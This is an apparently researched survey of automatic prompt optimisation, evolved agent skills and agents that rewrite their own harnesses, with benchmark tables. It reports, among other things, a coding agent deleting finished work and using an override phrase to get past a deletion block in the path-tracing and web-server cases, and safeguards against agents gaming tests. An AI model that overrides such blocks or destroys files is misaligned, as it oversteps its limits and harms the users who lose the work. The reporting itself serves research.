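AlphaEvolve and similar systems search for better code by rewriting it. The same kind of search can rewrite text, including a language model's instructions. This is useful because most people who build on a leading model can't access its weights, but they can change the text they give it.

### The first prompt optimisers

In 2022, Yongchao Zhou and colleagues introduced APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), which shows a language model some inputs and outputs, asks it what instruction could have produced them, tests the suggestions and keeps the best. OPRO, from Google DeepMind in 2023, also shows the model earlier prompts with their scores. Its best-known prompt told Google's PaLM 2 model to take a deep breath and work step by step. With it, the model scored 80.2% on school mathematics problems, compared with 71.8% for the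 standard "Let's think step by step". Promptbreeder, also from Google DeepMind in 2023, evolves a population of prompts together with the instructions for mutating them. DSPy, which Khattab and colleagues at Stanford released the same year, is for programs that call a language model several times. The programmer specifies each call's inputs and outputs, and an optimiser fills in the prompts. One of its optimisers, MIPROv2 (2024), drafts instructions and worked examples for every call and uses Bayesian optimisation to find a good combination.

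### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

These optimisers learn mainly from scores. A score of zero shows that a program failed, but not whether it looked up the wrong fact or misread the right one. The program's trace often shows which happened. *GEPA* (short for Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced an optimiser in which a language model reads the traces and works out what went wrong before it changes a prompt.

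GEPA keeps a pool of candidates, each of which is a complete set of prompts for one program. One round goes as follows:

1. Choose a parent from the pool.
2. Run it on a few training tasks. Record the traces, the scores and any written feedback from the evaluator, such as a compiler's error messages.
3. Pick one of the program's prompts, taking them in turn. A language model reads this prompt with the traces and feedback, and writes a new version.
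4. Run the program with the new prompt on the same few tasks, and discard the change unless the score has risen.
5. Score a successful candidate on a separate set of selection tasks and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the selection tasks.

One of the test programs answers questions that need facts from several documents. It searches once, summarises the results, and then writes a second search query. The original prompt for the second query was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA's version is about a page long, with instructions to use the second search to look for what is missing, because the first usually covers only one of the things in the question. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the program should search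 for the region.

The choice of parent in step 1 uses the scores on individual tasks. Suppose the pool holds three prompts and there are four selection tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | **0.9** | **0.8** | **0.8** | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| Prompt B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | **0.9** | 0.53 |
| Prompt C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.60 |

GEPA considers only prompts that have the best score on at least one task. Prompt A leads on three tasks and B on one, so GEPA picks A as the parent with 75% probability and B with 25%. It never picks C, even though C has a higher average than B. Prompt B evidently contains something useful for task 4 that the others lack, and a search that always built on A might never find it. If two prompts tie on a task, GEPA also drops any prompt that another prompt at least matches on every task and beats on one or more.

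This rule made a large difference in Agrawal and colleagues' tests. Across four benchmarks, GEPA averaged 61.3% with the rule, 54.9% when it always built on the best prompt, and 54.0% when it built on the top four. Gideoni and colleagues had found that elaborate rules for choosing which earlier programs to build on added little in program search. The findings are compatible, because the simple method that did well in Gideoni and colleagues' study picked earlier programs at random, which Agrawal and colleagues did not test.

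### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, the usual way to adapt a model to a task with a clear score, changes the model's weights. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model attempts each task several times, and training makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely. Both methods started from the same programs, running on Qwen3 8B, a small open model.

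| Benchmark | Original prompts | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
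| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

GRPO used 24,000 runs of the program on each benchmark, and GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100. GEPA used most of its runs to score candidate prompts. On most benchmarks, it produced the prompts from a few hundred training runs.

GRPO did better on AIME-2025, likely because a better instruction can specify what a model should search for but does little to help it solve a hard equation. The budget also favoured GEPA, since Agrawal and colleagues note that other teams have used up to hundreds of thousands of runs for GRPO. Their result therefore mainly shows that prompts are the better choice when runs are scarce. In the main comparison, GRPO adjusted only a small set of added weights, although training all the weights gave a similar result.

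GEPA also works on models with closed weights. It raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini over the same benchmarks from 53.0% to 65.2%, while MIPROv2 raised it to 58.7%. GEPA's prompts were up to nine times shorter than MIPROv2's, which include worked examples. Prompts that GEPA had developed on Qwen3 8B also worked on GPT-4.1 Mini without any changes, raising its average to 62.0%.

An optional step that merges prompts from two lines of descent was less reliable. It raised scores by about a point on GPT-4.1 Mini but lowered them by 2.5 points on Qwen3 8B, where the IFBench score fell to 28.2%, well below that of the original prompts.

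The search will also make a program worse if the score rewards that. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score, GEPA found a prompt that mixed trivia about honey and dolphins into correct instructions for AIME problems. This prompt lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini from 76% to 10%.

### From prompts to skills

An optimised prompt is made for one program, and the model reads all of it every time. As an agent takes on more kinds of work, a single prompt with instructions for all of them becomes very long. Skills split the instructions into packages that the agent opens only when it needs them.

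The forerunner was Voyager (2023), an agent by Wang and colleagues that plays Minecraft. Voyager sets itself a task, such as fighting a zombie, and writes code to do it. It runs the code in the game, revises it in response to errors and checks whether the task is complete. It saves working code in a library and later retrieves programs whose descriptions resemble the current task. The library grows without any change to the language model's weights.

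Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, counts six things that researchers now call a "skill", including code functions like Voyager's, short lessons in plain language, and small sets of trained weights. The most common form in recent work is a folder with a main file called SKILL.md, a format Anthropic introduced in October 2025. The illustrative file below is based on a skill that Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSkill*, obtained from an automatic search on questions about US Treasury reports.

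```
---
name: treasury-table-check
description: Use whenever you take a number from a Treasury table.
---
1. Note the row label and column heading next to each value.
2. Check that the value is not from a neighbouring cell.
3. Check that the heading is the measure in the question.
   Several measures have similar names.
4. Check the period: month, quarter or year.
To convert units, run scripts/convert.py.
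```

The agent reads the numbered steps only if a task matches the description, and it can run the script without reading its code.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million public skills, including some duplicates on different sites. An earlier count, in January 2026, found 37,000. The median instruction file has about 1,200 tokens, or roughly two pages. People wrote most of the early skills by hand. This takes time and knowledge of the subject, so researchers have tried to automate it.

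### How skills evolve

Most methods for evolving skills repeatedly collect failures, write or revise a skill, test it, and keep or discard it. In EvoSkill, three agents share the work. The first attempts a batch of training questions. The second examines the failures, using the traces and correct answers, and proposes a new skill or a change to an old one. It sees a log of earlier proposals and their results, so it can avoid repeating a bad idea. The third writes the skill folder, following a general skill for writing skills. The new version joins a short list of the best versions if it beats the weakest of them on a validation set.

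Three other methods change parts of this cycle. *Skill-R1* (Vishe, Surana and colleagues, 2026) trains a small separate model to write the skills. *SelfEvoSkill* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revises skills without outside scores. *SkillVine* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lets the search go back to old versions of a skill library and develop them in new directions.

| Method | Model doing the tasks | Benchmark | Compared with | Score before | Score after |
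|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSkill | Claude Opus 4.5 | OfficeQA | No skills | 60.6% | 67.9% |
| EvoSkill | Claude Opus 4.5 | SealQA | No skills | 26.6% | 38.7% |
| Skill-R1 | GPT-4o-mini | GAIA | No skills | 6.1% | 41.8% |
| Skill-R1 | GPT-4o-mini | WebWalker | No skills | 2.0% | 26.0% |
| SelfEvoSkill | Claude Opus 4.8 | SkillsBench | Curated skills | 56.7% | 73.9% |
| SkillVine | DeepSeek-V4-flash | SpreadsheetBench | A single line of versions | 48.0% | 71.5% |

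The rows can't be ranked against each other, because the models, the benchmarks and the help that each method received all differ.

EvoSkill's results come from held-out questions, so they are good evidence that the skills carry over to new questions. OfficeQA's questions cover 89,000 pages of Treasury reports. A single search with 24 training questions raised accuracy to 65.8%, and combining the skills from several searches gave the 67.9% in the table. But Alzubi and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and the validation set had 17 questions, so each question changed a version's score by almost six points. They also took a skill from SealQA, where web searches return conflicting results, and used it unchanged on another search benchmark, BrowseComp. The skill is an instruction to keep searching and to check several sources before answering. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 48.8%, or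 about seven more correct answers out of 128.

Alzubi and colleagues argue that skills transfer better than optimised prompts, which they describe as tightly tied to one model and task. But GEPA's prompts carried over from Qwen3 8B to GPT-4.1 Mini, so the difference may be smaller than they suggest.

### Training a model to write skills

In Skill-R1, the model that performs the tasks stays fixed, while reinforcement learning changes the weights of the skill writer, a version of Qwen3 with four billion parameters. For each task, the writer produces a skill, the fixed model attempts the task several times with it, and a verifier scores the attempts. The writer sees these results and produces the next skill. The training signal for attempt $i$ in round $g$ is

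$$A_i = (r_i - \bar{r}_g) + \lambda\,(\bar{r}_g - \bar{r}_{g-1})$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's score, $\bar{r}_g$ is the average score in this round and $\bar{r}_{g-1}$ is the average in the round before. Suppose two of four attempts succeed, only one of four succeeded with the previous skill, and $\lambda = 1$. Each success gets a signal of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. These average to 0.25, which is exactly the improvement over the previous skill. The first bracket cancels out over the attempts that share a skill, so the second does most of the work of teaching the writer which revisions help.

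The rise from 6.1% to 41.8% on GAIA, a set of 165 practical research tasks, overstates what the training achieved. The skill writer revises its skill for the same task after learning which attempts were correct, and the model without skills gets no such help. Vishe and colleagues measured 30.9% on GAIA and 19% on WebWalker, a test of web navigation, with an untrained writer in the same loop. Training the writer therefore added about 11 points on GAIA and 7 on WebWalker. The starting skills also came from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, which had studied GPT-4o-mini's attempts at ten tasks.

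### Revising a skill without scores

A company that wants an agent to do a new job may have no correct answers to check its work against. SelfEvoSkill needs only the task, its files and an existing skill. The agent does the task once with the skill and once without it, from the same starting point. If it makes the same mistake in both runs, the skill probably didn't cause it. If the mistake appears only with the skill, a language model looks for the passage that caused it and rewrites that passage. The system also turns explicit requirements in the task description into automatic checks and rejects any revision that fails them.

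In one case, the agent had to remove identifying details from a research paper while keeping at least 60% of the text. The skill required it to stop unless more than 80% remained, so the agent rejected valid results. The comparison revealed this mistake, and the revised skill used the correct limit. The task's benchmark score rose from 0 to 1.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the run without the skill was useful by replacing it with a second run that used the skill. The average score with the open model GLM-5.2 fell from 64.0% to 59.4%. Two runs with the same skill still differ by chance, and the system sometimes rewrote a good skill because of such a difference.

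Correct instructions did not always help. Gao and colleagues examined 25 tasks that the agent still failed after the revision. In 14 of them, the skill contained the right guidance, but the agent did not follow it properly.

### Returning to earlier versions

An edit to a skill can help with today's tasks and get in the way of tomorrow's. If a system keeps only the latest version of its skill library, it cannot undo that edit. SkillVine saves every version. It updates one main line, called the trunk, with each batch of training tasks, and also grows two branches from other versions. Some branches start from the version with the highest validation accuracy. Others favour versions that the search has rarely built on and that can do what the trunk can't, which SkillVine measures as

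$$C = \frac{\text{trunk failures that the version solves}}{\text{all trunk failures}} - 1.6 \times \frac{\text{trunk successes that the version fails}}{\text{all trunk successes}}$$

If the trunk fails 10 of 40 validation tasks, and an old version solves 4 of those 10 but fails 3 of the other 30, $C$ is 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.24. Like GEPA's selection rule, this keeps a version under consideration for its unusual strengths even if its average score is mediocre. When an update to the trunk is rejected, the batch may be misleading, so SkillVine tests the edits in each branch one at a time.

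Liu and colleagues ran SkillVine and six other methods on five benchmarks with two models. SkillVine had the best test score in nine of the ten benchmark-model pairs. The exception was a mathematics benchmark with Qwen3.8-Flash, where a system built on GEPA scored 42.5% and SkillVine scored 39.6%. In all ten pairs, SkillVine's best library came from a branch.

The large gain in the table came from DeepSeek-V4-flash on spreadsheet tasks, and guided branching seems to account for much of it. SkillVine reached 71.5% there, while trying three updates per step on a single line of versions reached 64.4% and branching from random versions reached 53.4%. With Qwen3.8-Flash, SkillVine led the next best method by about two points or less on every benchmark it won, so some of those wins could be due to chance.

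### Do models write skills as well as people?

All these methods assume that a language model can write down useful procedures. SkillsBench tests this assumption on 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and the natural sciences. Most of the tasks would take a specialist one to several hours. Each task comes with curated skills, which contributors wrote from experience or chose from public collections. The skills have to cover a class of problems, and reviewers rejected any that gave away the answer to the task. Automatic tests check whether the agent has succeeded.

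Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness with and without the curated skills. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. For three combinations, they also tested having the agent first write its own skills, using an Anthropic skill on how to write them, and then do the task with only the skills it had written.

| Harness and model | No skills | Curated skills | Change with self-written skills |
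|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | −8.1 points |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | −11.5 points |

The agents did worse with their own skills than with none. Li and colleagues traced this to three causes. Some agents never opened the skills they had written, some spent so much effort writing skills that they had too little left for the task, and some wrote skills that were confidently wrong. Only the last is a failure of knowledge, so the figures probably exaggerate how bad the written advice was. In an earlier version of the benchmark, which *SoK* (2026) summarises, the drop was just 1.3 points with older combinations of model and harness. Self-written skills gave no benefit on average in either version.

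The agents in this test wrote their skills before attempting the task, so they had no failures to learn from. Results are better when a system can test what it writes. The survey *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes CoEvoSkills, a system whose evolved skills outperformed human-curated ones. It also reports that outside feedback proved essential on SkillLearnBench, a benchmark with 20 kinds of task and several variants of each, because without it errors build up from one revision to the next. SelfEvoSkill works without scores, but it still runs every revision and checks the output against the task's requirements.

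SelfEvoSkill scored 73.9% on SkillsBench tasks, compared with 56.7% for the curated skills, but the comparison favors the system. It started from the curated skills, so people had already supplied much of the content. It also adapted each skill to the same task on which Gao and colleagues then tested it, whereas the people who wrote the curated skills had to cover a whole class of problems. Both figures count the better of two attempts, which raises them.

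SkillsBench scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Gao and colleagues list 71.1% for CoEvoSkills and 51.2% for another method, SkillRevise, but the two teams used different versions of the tasks. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) found that the 87 tasks in a later release included only 79 of the 86 that SkillRevise had used, and that some of the shared tasks had changed.

A fair comparison would let a system develop skills on some tasks, then test them against human-written skills on new tasks of the same kind. EvoSkill and SkillVine were tested on new tasks, but against other automatic methods or no skills. The evidence so far supports the narrower conclusion that models can improve skills when they can test them, but are poor at writing them from scratch without testing.

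### Why more skills can make an agent worse

An automatic system can write skills much faster than a person can read them, but Li and colleagues found that skills helped least when they were very long or when a task had many of them. Tasks with two or three curated skills gained 19.0 points on average, while tasks with four or more gained 10.1. Skills of standard length added 21.5 points, while the most exhaustive ones added 0.7. Even curated skills lowered the score on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because they prescribed a more elaborate procedure than the task needed.

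Agents also have trouble choosing among skills. In SkillsBench, agents received only the skills for their task and usually found them. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), performance dropped substantially when agents had to decide which skills to load or search for them in a collection of 34,000. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Song and Wei in which expanding a library to 202 skills cut performance by up to 21%, largely because agents picked the wrong skill more often. Improving a library therefore also means deleting and merging skills.

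### What people still contribute

These methods now automate much of prompt engineering, which involves reading failed runs, guessing the cause, rewording an instruction and trying again. They work from a few dozen examples and produce text that a person can read and correct, which is rarely true of a change to a model's weights.

People still provide the tasks and, in most methods, the correct answers or automatic tests. They also design the program that uses the prompts. GEPA can reword the instruction for a second search but cannot add a third, because the tools and the order of the calls are fixed. Methods that rewrite the whole harness can change those.

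Specialist knowledge is harder to automate than wording. On SkillsBench, curated skills added the most in the natural sciences (28.8 points) and the least in mathematics and software engineering (about 10 to 12). Li and colleagues attribute this to how much of each field's procedures the models had already learned in training. A search can recover some of the missing knowledge from failures, as EvoSkill did with the Treasury tables, but only where a test detects the mistake.

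Someone also has to check what the new instructions permit. SelfEvoSkill rejects revisions that expose passwords or delete protected content, but Gao and colleagues still advise that a person review an evolved skill before anyone uses it outside a test environment.

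## How do agents rewrite the harness that an agent runs in?

GEPA and the skill methods change what a model reads but leave the surrounding program as engineers wrote it. A better prompt may not help if that program cuts off an important error message or ends a run too early. Since 2024, researchers have also let agents rewrite the program itself.

### What a harness does during one task

Terminal-Bench 2 consists of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into an isolated computer environment, or sandbox. In one task, the agent has to count the tokens in part of a dataset and write the number to a file. A harness handles such a task roughly as follows:

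1. It puts together the model's first input: the system prompt (standing instructions), the task, descriptions of the tools, the names of any skills, and notes saved from earlier work.
2. It sends this input to the model, which replies with a tool call, such as a command that lists the files.
3. It runs the command in the sandbox, shortens the output if necessary and adds it to the conversation.
4. It runs any middleware, which is code that acts between steps. Middleware can warn the model that it keeps repeating a failed command, or replace old messages with a summary when the conversation gets too long.
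5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the model reports that it has finished or the run reaches a limit. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, allow 300 model calls and one hour per task.
6. Before it accepts that the work is finished, it may make the model go through a checklist or run a test.

The benchmark's own tests then examine the files that the agent left behind.

In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the language model MiniMax M2.5 on the counting task with two harnesses, keeping the weights the same. With a bare harness, the agent kept exploring the dataset and never wrote an answer file. The revised harness included an instruction to create the required file early and a reminder, after 50 tool calls, to stop repeating itself. In that run, the agent found the right part of the data, computed the count, wrote the file and read it back.

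Two runs can differ by chance, but there are also large differences over whole benchmarks. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists leaderboard results for Terminal-Bench 2 in which Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 13.9% of tasks with the OpenHands harness and 35.5% with Goose.

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) defines the score that a harness search optimizes as an average over both tasks and repeated runs. A harness can therefore raise the score by making a model reliably solve tasks that it already solves some of the time.

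### Agents that program agents

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), a 2024 paper by Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, proposes a search over whole agents in which a language model, called the meta-agent, designs the agents. The meta-agent reads an archive of earlier agents, describes an idea for a new one and writes it as a function in code. It then reviews the design twice to check that it is new. If the agent produces errors when it runs, the meta-agent can repair it up to five times. The search then adds the agent and its score to the archive. The researchers supplied basic functions for calling a language model, because it would be inefficient for the meta-agent to write them from scratch.

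AFlow, also from 2024, searches over workflows. A workflow sets which model calls and tools run and in what order, for example drafting an answer, testing it and then revising it.

An archive of code and scores shows which agents did well but gives little information about why the others failed. The harness systems of 2026 also use the agents' execution traces.

### Searching with the full record

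Meta-Harness uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, to propose new harnesses. Each harness tested so far has a folder with its code, scores and traces. In every round, the agent searches these folders and writes one or more new harnesses, which a separate program then tests. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds.

One evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of records, far more than a model can read at once, so the agent has to choose what to open. During the search on Terminal-Bench 2, it opened a median of 82 files per round, with code and traces each making up about 40%. Lee and colleagues set no rule for which earlier harness the agent builds on, so it can start from any of them or combine several.

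Lee and colleagues first tested the method on text classification. A fixed model receives labelled examples one at a time, and the harness selects which to store and show the model when a new case arrives. Across three datasets, the model predicts criminal charges from case descriptions, diseases from symptoms, and the starting materials of a chemical reaction from its product.

The selected harness averaged 48.6% accuracy, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the best hand-designed harness in the comparison. It added about 11,400 tokens of context, less than a quarter of ACE's 50,800. It was more accurate than ACE on criminal charges (45% against 29%) and diseases (86.8% against 77.8%), but slightly less accurate on chemistry (14% against 16%). The new harness lists every possible label, shows the most relevant example of each, and then places similar examples with different labels side by side.

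Lee and colleagues also used the search tasks to compare several ways of finding a harness, giving each the same number of candidates to test.

| Search method | Best accuracy on the search tasks |
|---|---|
| GEPA | 40.2% |
| OpenEvolve, an open-source program in the style of AlphaEvolve | 43.3% |
| Independent sampling | 44.2% |
| TTT-Discover | 45.6% |
| Meta-Harness with scores and code only | 41.3% |
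| Meta-Harness with scores, code and written summaries | 38.7% |
| Meta-Harness with full traces | 56.7% |

Independent sampling did about as well as the more elaborate methods, which fits what Gideoni and colleagues found in program search. Meta-Harness did much better, but only when the agent could read the traces. It probably uses more compute per candidate because the agent reads so much, and the table does not adjust for this.

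In mathematics, less of the gain came from the search for a better harness. Lee and colleagues searched for a harness that helps a model solve olympiad-level problems by retrieving similar ones from a collection of more than 500,000 solved problems. The harness they found uses keywords to sort each problem into combinatorics, geometry, number theory or other, and retrieves examples differently for each category. On 200 new problems, it raised the average accuracy of five models from 34.1% to 38.8%, a gain of 4.7 points. Ordinary keyword retrieval already gained 3.4 points, and retrieving five examples by meaning gained 4.0, so the discovered rules added only about a point over simple retrieval.

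Lee and colleagues describe all five models as held out, but they had used one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, to select the harness. Including it did not inflate the average gain, which is slightly larger without it, at about 5.1 points.

On Terminal-Bench 2, the search started from strong public harnesses, including Terminus-KIRA. With Claude Opus 4.6, the new harness passed 76.4% of tasks, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA. The leaderboard lists another harness, ForgeCode, at 81.8%, but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that score from its public code. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the new harness passed 37.6% of tasks, which was 2.1 points more than Goose, the previous best.

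These gains amount to about two tasks out of 89, and the search used the same 89 tasks as the final score. Lee and colleagues checked the code for text specific to single tasks. They also argue that coding models tend to write general procedures, and that hard-coded answers would be easy to spot in the code. The ALFWorld harness, with its table of object locations, is a counterexample to the first claim but supports the second.

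The search log shows how the agent uses the record. Its first two harnesses each combined a repair to the control code with a new prompt, and both lost about six points. In the third round, the agent attributed the losses to the prompt, which told the model to clean up and so led it to delete files it still needed. With the repairs but not the new prompt, the score fell by only about one point. Three more attempts to change the control code or the prompt also failed.

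In the seventh round, the agent kept the existing code unchanged and added one command that runs before the first model call. The command lists the files, programming languages and package managers in the sandbox, which saves the model two to four exploratory steps. This harness was the best so far. The finished harness did better than Terminus-KIRA on seven tasks, all of which needed specialised software.

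### Edits with predictions attached

Agentic Harness Engineering requires the agent to predict the effect of every edit. The system divides the harness into seven kinds of component: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware, skills, sub-agents (helpers with a separate conversation) and long-term memory. Each kind has its own files, so the system can undo one change without touching the rest. A round goes as follows:

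1. The coding agent attempts every task twice.
2. The system compares the results with the predictions attached to the previous edits, and undoes edits that did not work.
3. A debugging agent reads the traces and writes a report on each task, with an overview of all of them.
4. An editing agent reads the reports, and the original traces if necessary, and changes one or more components.
5. For each change, it records the evidence, the suspected cause, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break.

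Tasks that an agent passes on one run and fails on another are especially useful, because the editing agent can compare the two traces, find where they diverge and make the successful approach the default.

All three agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The starting harness had one tool, for running shell commands, and passed 69.7% of Terminal-Bench 2. Codex, OpenAI's own harness, passed 71.9%. After ten rounds and about 32 hours, the best version passed 77.0%. This score also comes from the tasks that guided the edits and is the highest of several, so some of the gain may be luck.

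To find out which components mattered, Lin and colleagues put them into the starting harness one at a time.

| Evolved components in use | All 89 tasks | 55 medium tasks | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 78.2% | 51.7% |
| Long-term memory | 75.3% | 83.6% | 63.3% |
| Tools | 73.0% | 87.3% | 46.7% |
| Middleware | 71.9% | 81.8% | 50.0% |
| System prompt | 67.4% | 78.2% | 46.7% |
| All four | 77.0% | 88.2% | 53.3% |

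The memory held 12 lessons about specific pitfalls, such as how to leave enough margin on a performance target. The shell tool had grown to 1,364 lines and showed the agent relevant hints from nearby files. The middleware forced one last check before the agent finished. The system prompt had gained 79 lines of general rules and lowered the score when used alone. Each task is worth 1.1 points, so the middleware and the prompt each changed the score by only two tasks, which could be chance.

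Lin and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from the harness's structure, not from prose advice. But the memory that helped most is also prose, and the results fit at least as well with the idea that specific lessons help more than general rules.

The separate gains from memory, tools and middleware add up to 11.1 points, but the full harness gained 7.3. Several components prompt the agent to recheck its work before finishing, so together they waste steps on repeated checks. On hard tasks, memory alone beat the full harness by 10 points.

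The editing agent was much better at predicting which tasks would improve than which would get worse. Of the tasks it expected to fix, 33.7% improved, compared with 6.5% for random guesses. It predicted only 11.1% of the tasks that got worse, compared with 5.4% for random guesses.

The system also drew on other engineers' work. During the first round, separate agents read the framework's source code and searched the web for the prompts, code and failed experiments of leading coding-agent teams. They wrote up the findings as skills for the editing agent. The component tests do not show how much this contributed.

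### From a deleted image to an accepted edit

In a Terminal-Bench 2 task called path-tracing, the agent has to write a program that renders a scene as an image. The benchmark's tests compare the image file with a reference, pixel by pixel. In the fourth round, the agent produced a correct image in both attempts but failed each time because, after checking the image, it ran a cleanup command that deleted it along with the working files.

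The system prompt already included advice against destroying finished work. The editing agent made that rule more explicit and also changed the shell tool. When a final check succeeds, the tool now records which files the check used. If a later command would delete one of them, the tool blocks the command and returns a message naming the file. The agent using the tool can override the block by adding a special phrase to its command, but must then check its work again.

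The editing agent predicted that these changes would fix path-tracing and three other tasks. In both attempts in the fifth round, the coding agent again rendered a correct image and again tried to delete it, despite the written rule. The tool blocked the command, the agent left the file in place, and both attempts passed. Gao and colleagues also found that agents often failed to follow correct guidance in skills.

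Two of the other three tasks also recovered. The third, which involves setting up a web server, improved only partly. By the seventh round it was failing again, because the agent used the override to delete a working web page and leave everything clean for grading. The editing agent then made the block impossible to override in such cases. Both attempts at the task passed in the eighth round, which had the highest overall score of the run.

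### A model that repairs its own harness

In Meta-Harness, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote harnesses for models that were mostly weaker than it was. In Self-Harness, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a model improves its own harness. Zhang and colleagues tested MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

On Terminal-Bench 2, the starting harness had a three-sentence system prompt and basic tools for files and shell commands. It had no skills or sub-agents, and its protection against endless loops was switched off.

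In each round, the model attempts two sets of tasks. The system groups the failures in the first set by what the tests rejected and which behaviour of the agent caused it. The model then sees the main groups and proposes several small edits, each aimed at one cause. It never sees the traces from the second set. The system tests each edit on both sets and accepts it only if

$$\Delta_{\text{in}} \ge 0, \qquad \Delta_{\text{ho}} \ge 0, \qquad \max(\Delta_{\text{in}}, \Delta_{\text{ho}}) > 0$$

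where $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{ho}}$ are the changes in the number of passes on the first and second sets. An edit that gains five passes on one set and loses one on the other fails this test. If several edits pass, the system merges them.

Pass rates on the second set, which Zhang and colleagues call held out, rose for every model on all three benchmarks.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
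|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 34.8% → 40.9% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% → 38.1% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% → 57.1% | 48.5% → 50.0% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

The Terminal-Bench percentages are consistent with 21 tasks attempted twice each, which would make the gains nine, six and six more passes out of 42. SWE-bench Verified had 33 tasks in this set, and GLM-5 gained one more pass on them.

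The results on these tasks were also used to decide which edits to keep, so although their traces stayed hidden, they are closer to validation tasks than to held-out ones. The rule rejects any edit that lowers either score, which partly explains why both scores rose in all nine combinations. An edit that scored well on these tasks by chance was also more likely to be kept.

The largest gain came on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps for payments, music and other everyday purposes. It also provides the strongest evidence, because its second set had 90 tasks. GLM-5 had been reading only the first page of long lists, and writing an answer when a task only required an action. Its harness gained two rules, to read every page and to leave the answer empty for such tasks, and its score rose from 41.1% to 77.8%. An engineer would probably have noticed both problems after reading a few failed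 traces. The result shows that the model can find and correct such mistakes itself, but it is little evidence of how much the model could improve a mature harness.

The model runs in the current harness when it proposes edits, so an accepted edit can also affect later proposals. But Zhang and colleagues select edits only for their effect on the tasks. Projects such as the Darwin Gödel Machine aim more directly at agents that get better at improving themselves.

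### How the three systems compare

| | Meta-Harness | Agentic Harness Engineering | Self-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | An agent running the same model as the coding agent | The model that does the tasks |
| Evidence | Code, scores and traces of all earlier harnesses | A report on each task, with traces available | Groups of similar failures and a record of earlier edits |
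| Starting harness | Published harnesses | One shell tool | Short prompt and basic tools |
| Acceptance rule | Keeps every harness on record and returns the best | Installs an edit, then undoes it if it does not work | Accepts an edit only if neither set of tasks gets worse |
| Reported cost | A few hours for about 60 harnesses | 32 hours and about 1,800 task attempts | 128 task attempts per edit on Terminal-Bench 2 |

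Nobody has run all three from the same starting point, so it is unclear from the scores which method is best. The systems that started with almost nothing had more room to improve than Meta-Harness, which had to beat harnesses that engineers had already tuned for Terminal-Bench 2. A finished harness's results on other benchmarks and models are better evidence of its value than its score on the tasks used to develop it.

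The systems also differ in whether the proposer needs raw traces. Summaries did not help in Lee and colleagues' test, yet Lin and colleagues' agents worked mainly from reports. A report that identifies the cause of each failure may contain more useful detail than a general summary, and the editing agent could check it against the trace. Lee and colleagues ran their test only on text classification, so the result may not apply to coding agents.

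Harmful edits were common in all three systems. Meta-Harness produced six harmful edits in a row, and the agents in Lin and colleagues' study rarely foresaw what their edits would break. These failures support Self-Harness's practice of testing an edit before installing it, although each test takes a lot of resources. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah, 2026) also recommends small changes that must pass a test.

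### What engineers still set up

Agents can now do most of the routine work of harness engineering. They read long traces, look for the cause of a failure, write the code to fix it and learn from edits that made things worse. According to Lee and colleagues, this became practical only around early 2026, once coding agents had improved enough.

Engineers still choose the tasks and write the tests that determine whether an attempt has passed. They also divide the harness into parts that an agent can safely edit, and set limits on what it may change. Lin and colleagues made the tests, the run records and the model's settings read-only so that an agent couldn't raise the score by disabling a test or giving the model more time to reason. Zhang and colleagues think a rule based only on pass rates would be too weak for higher-stakes changes.

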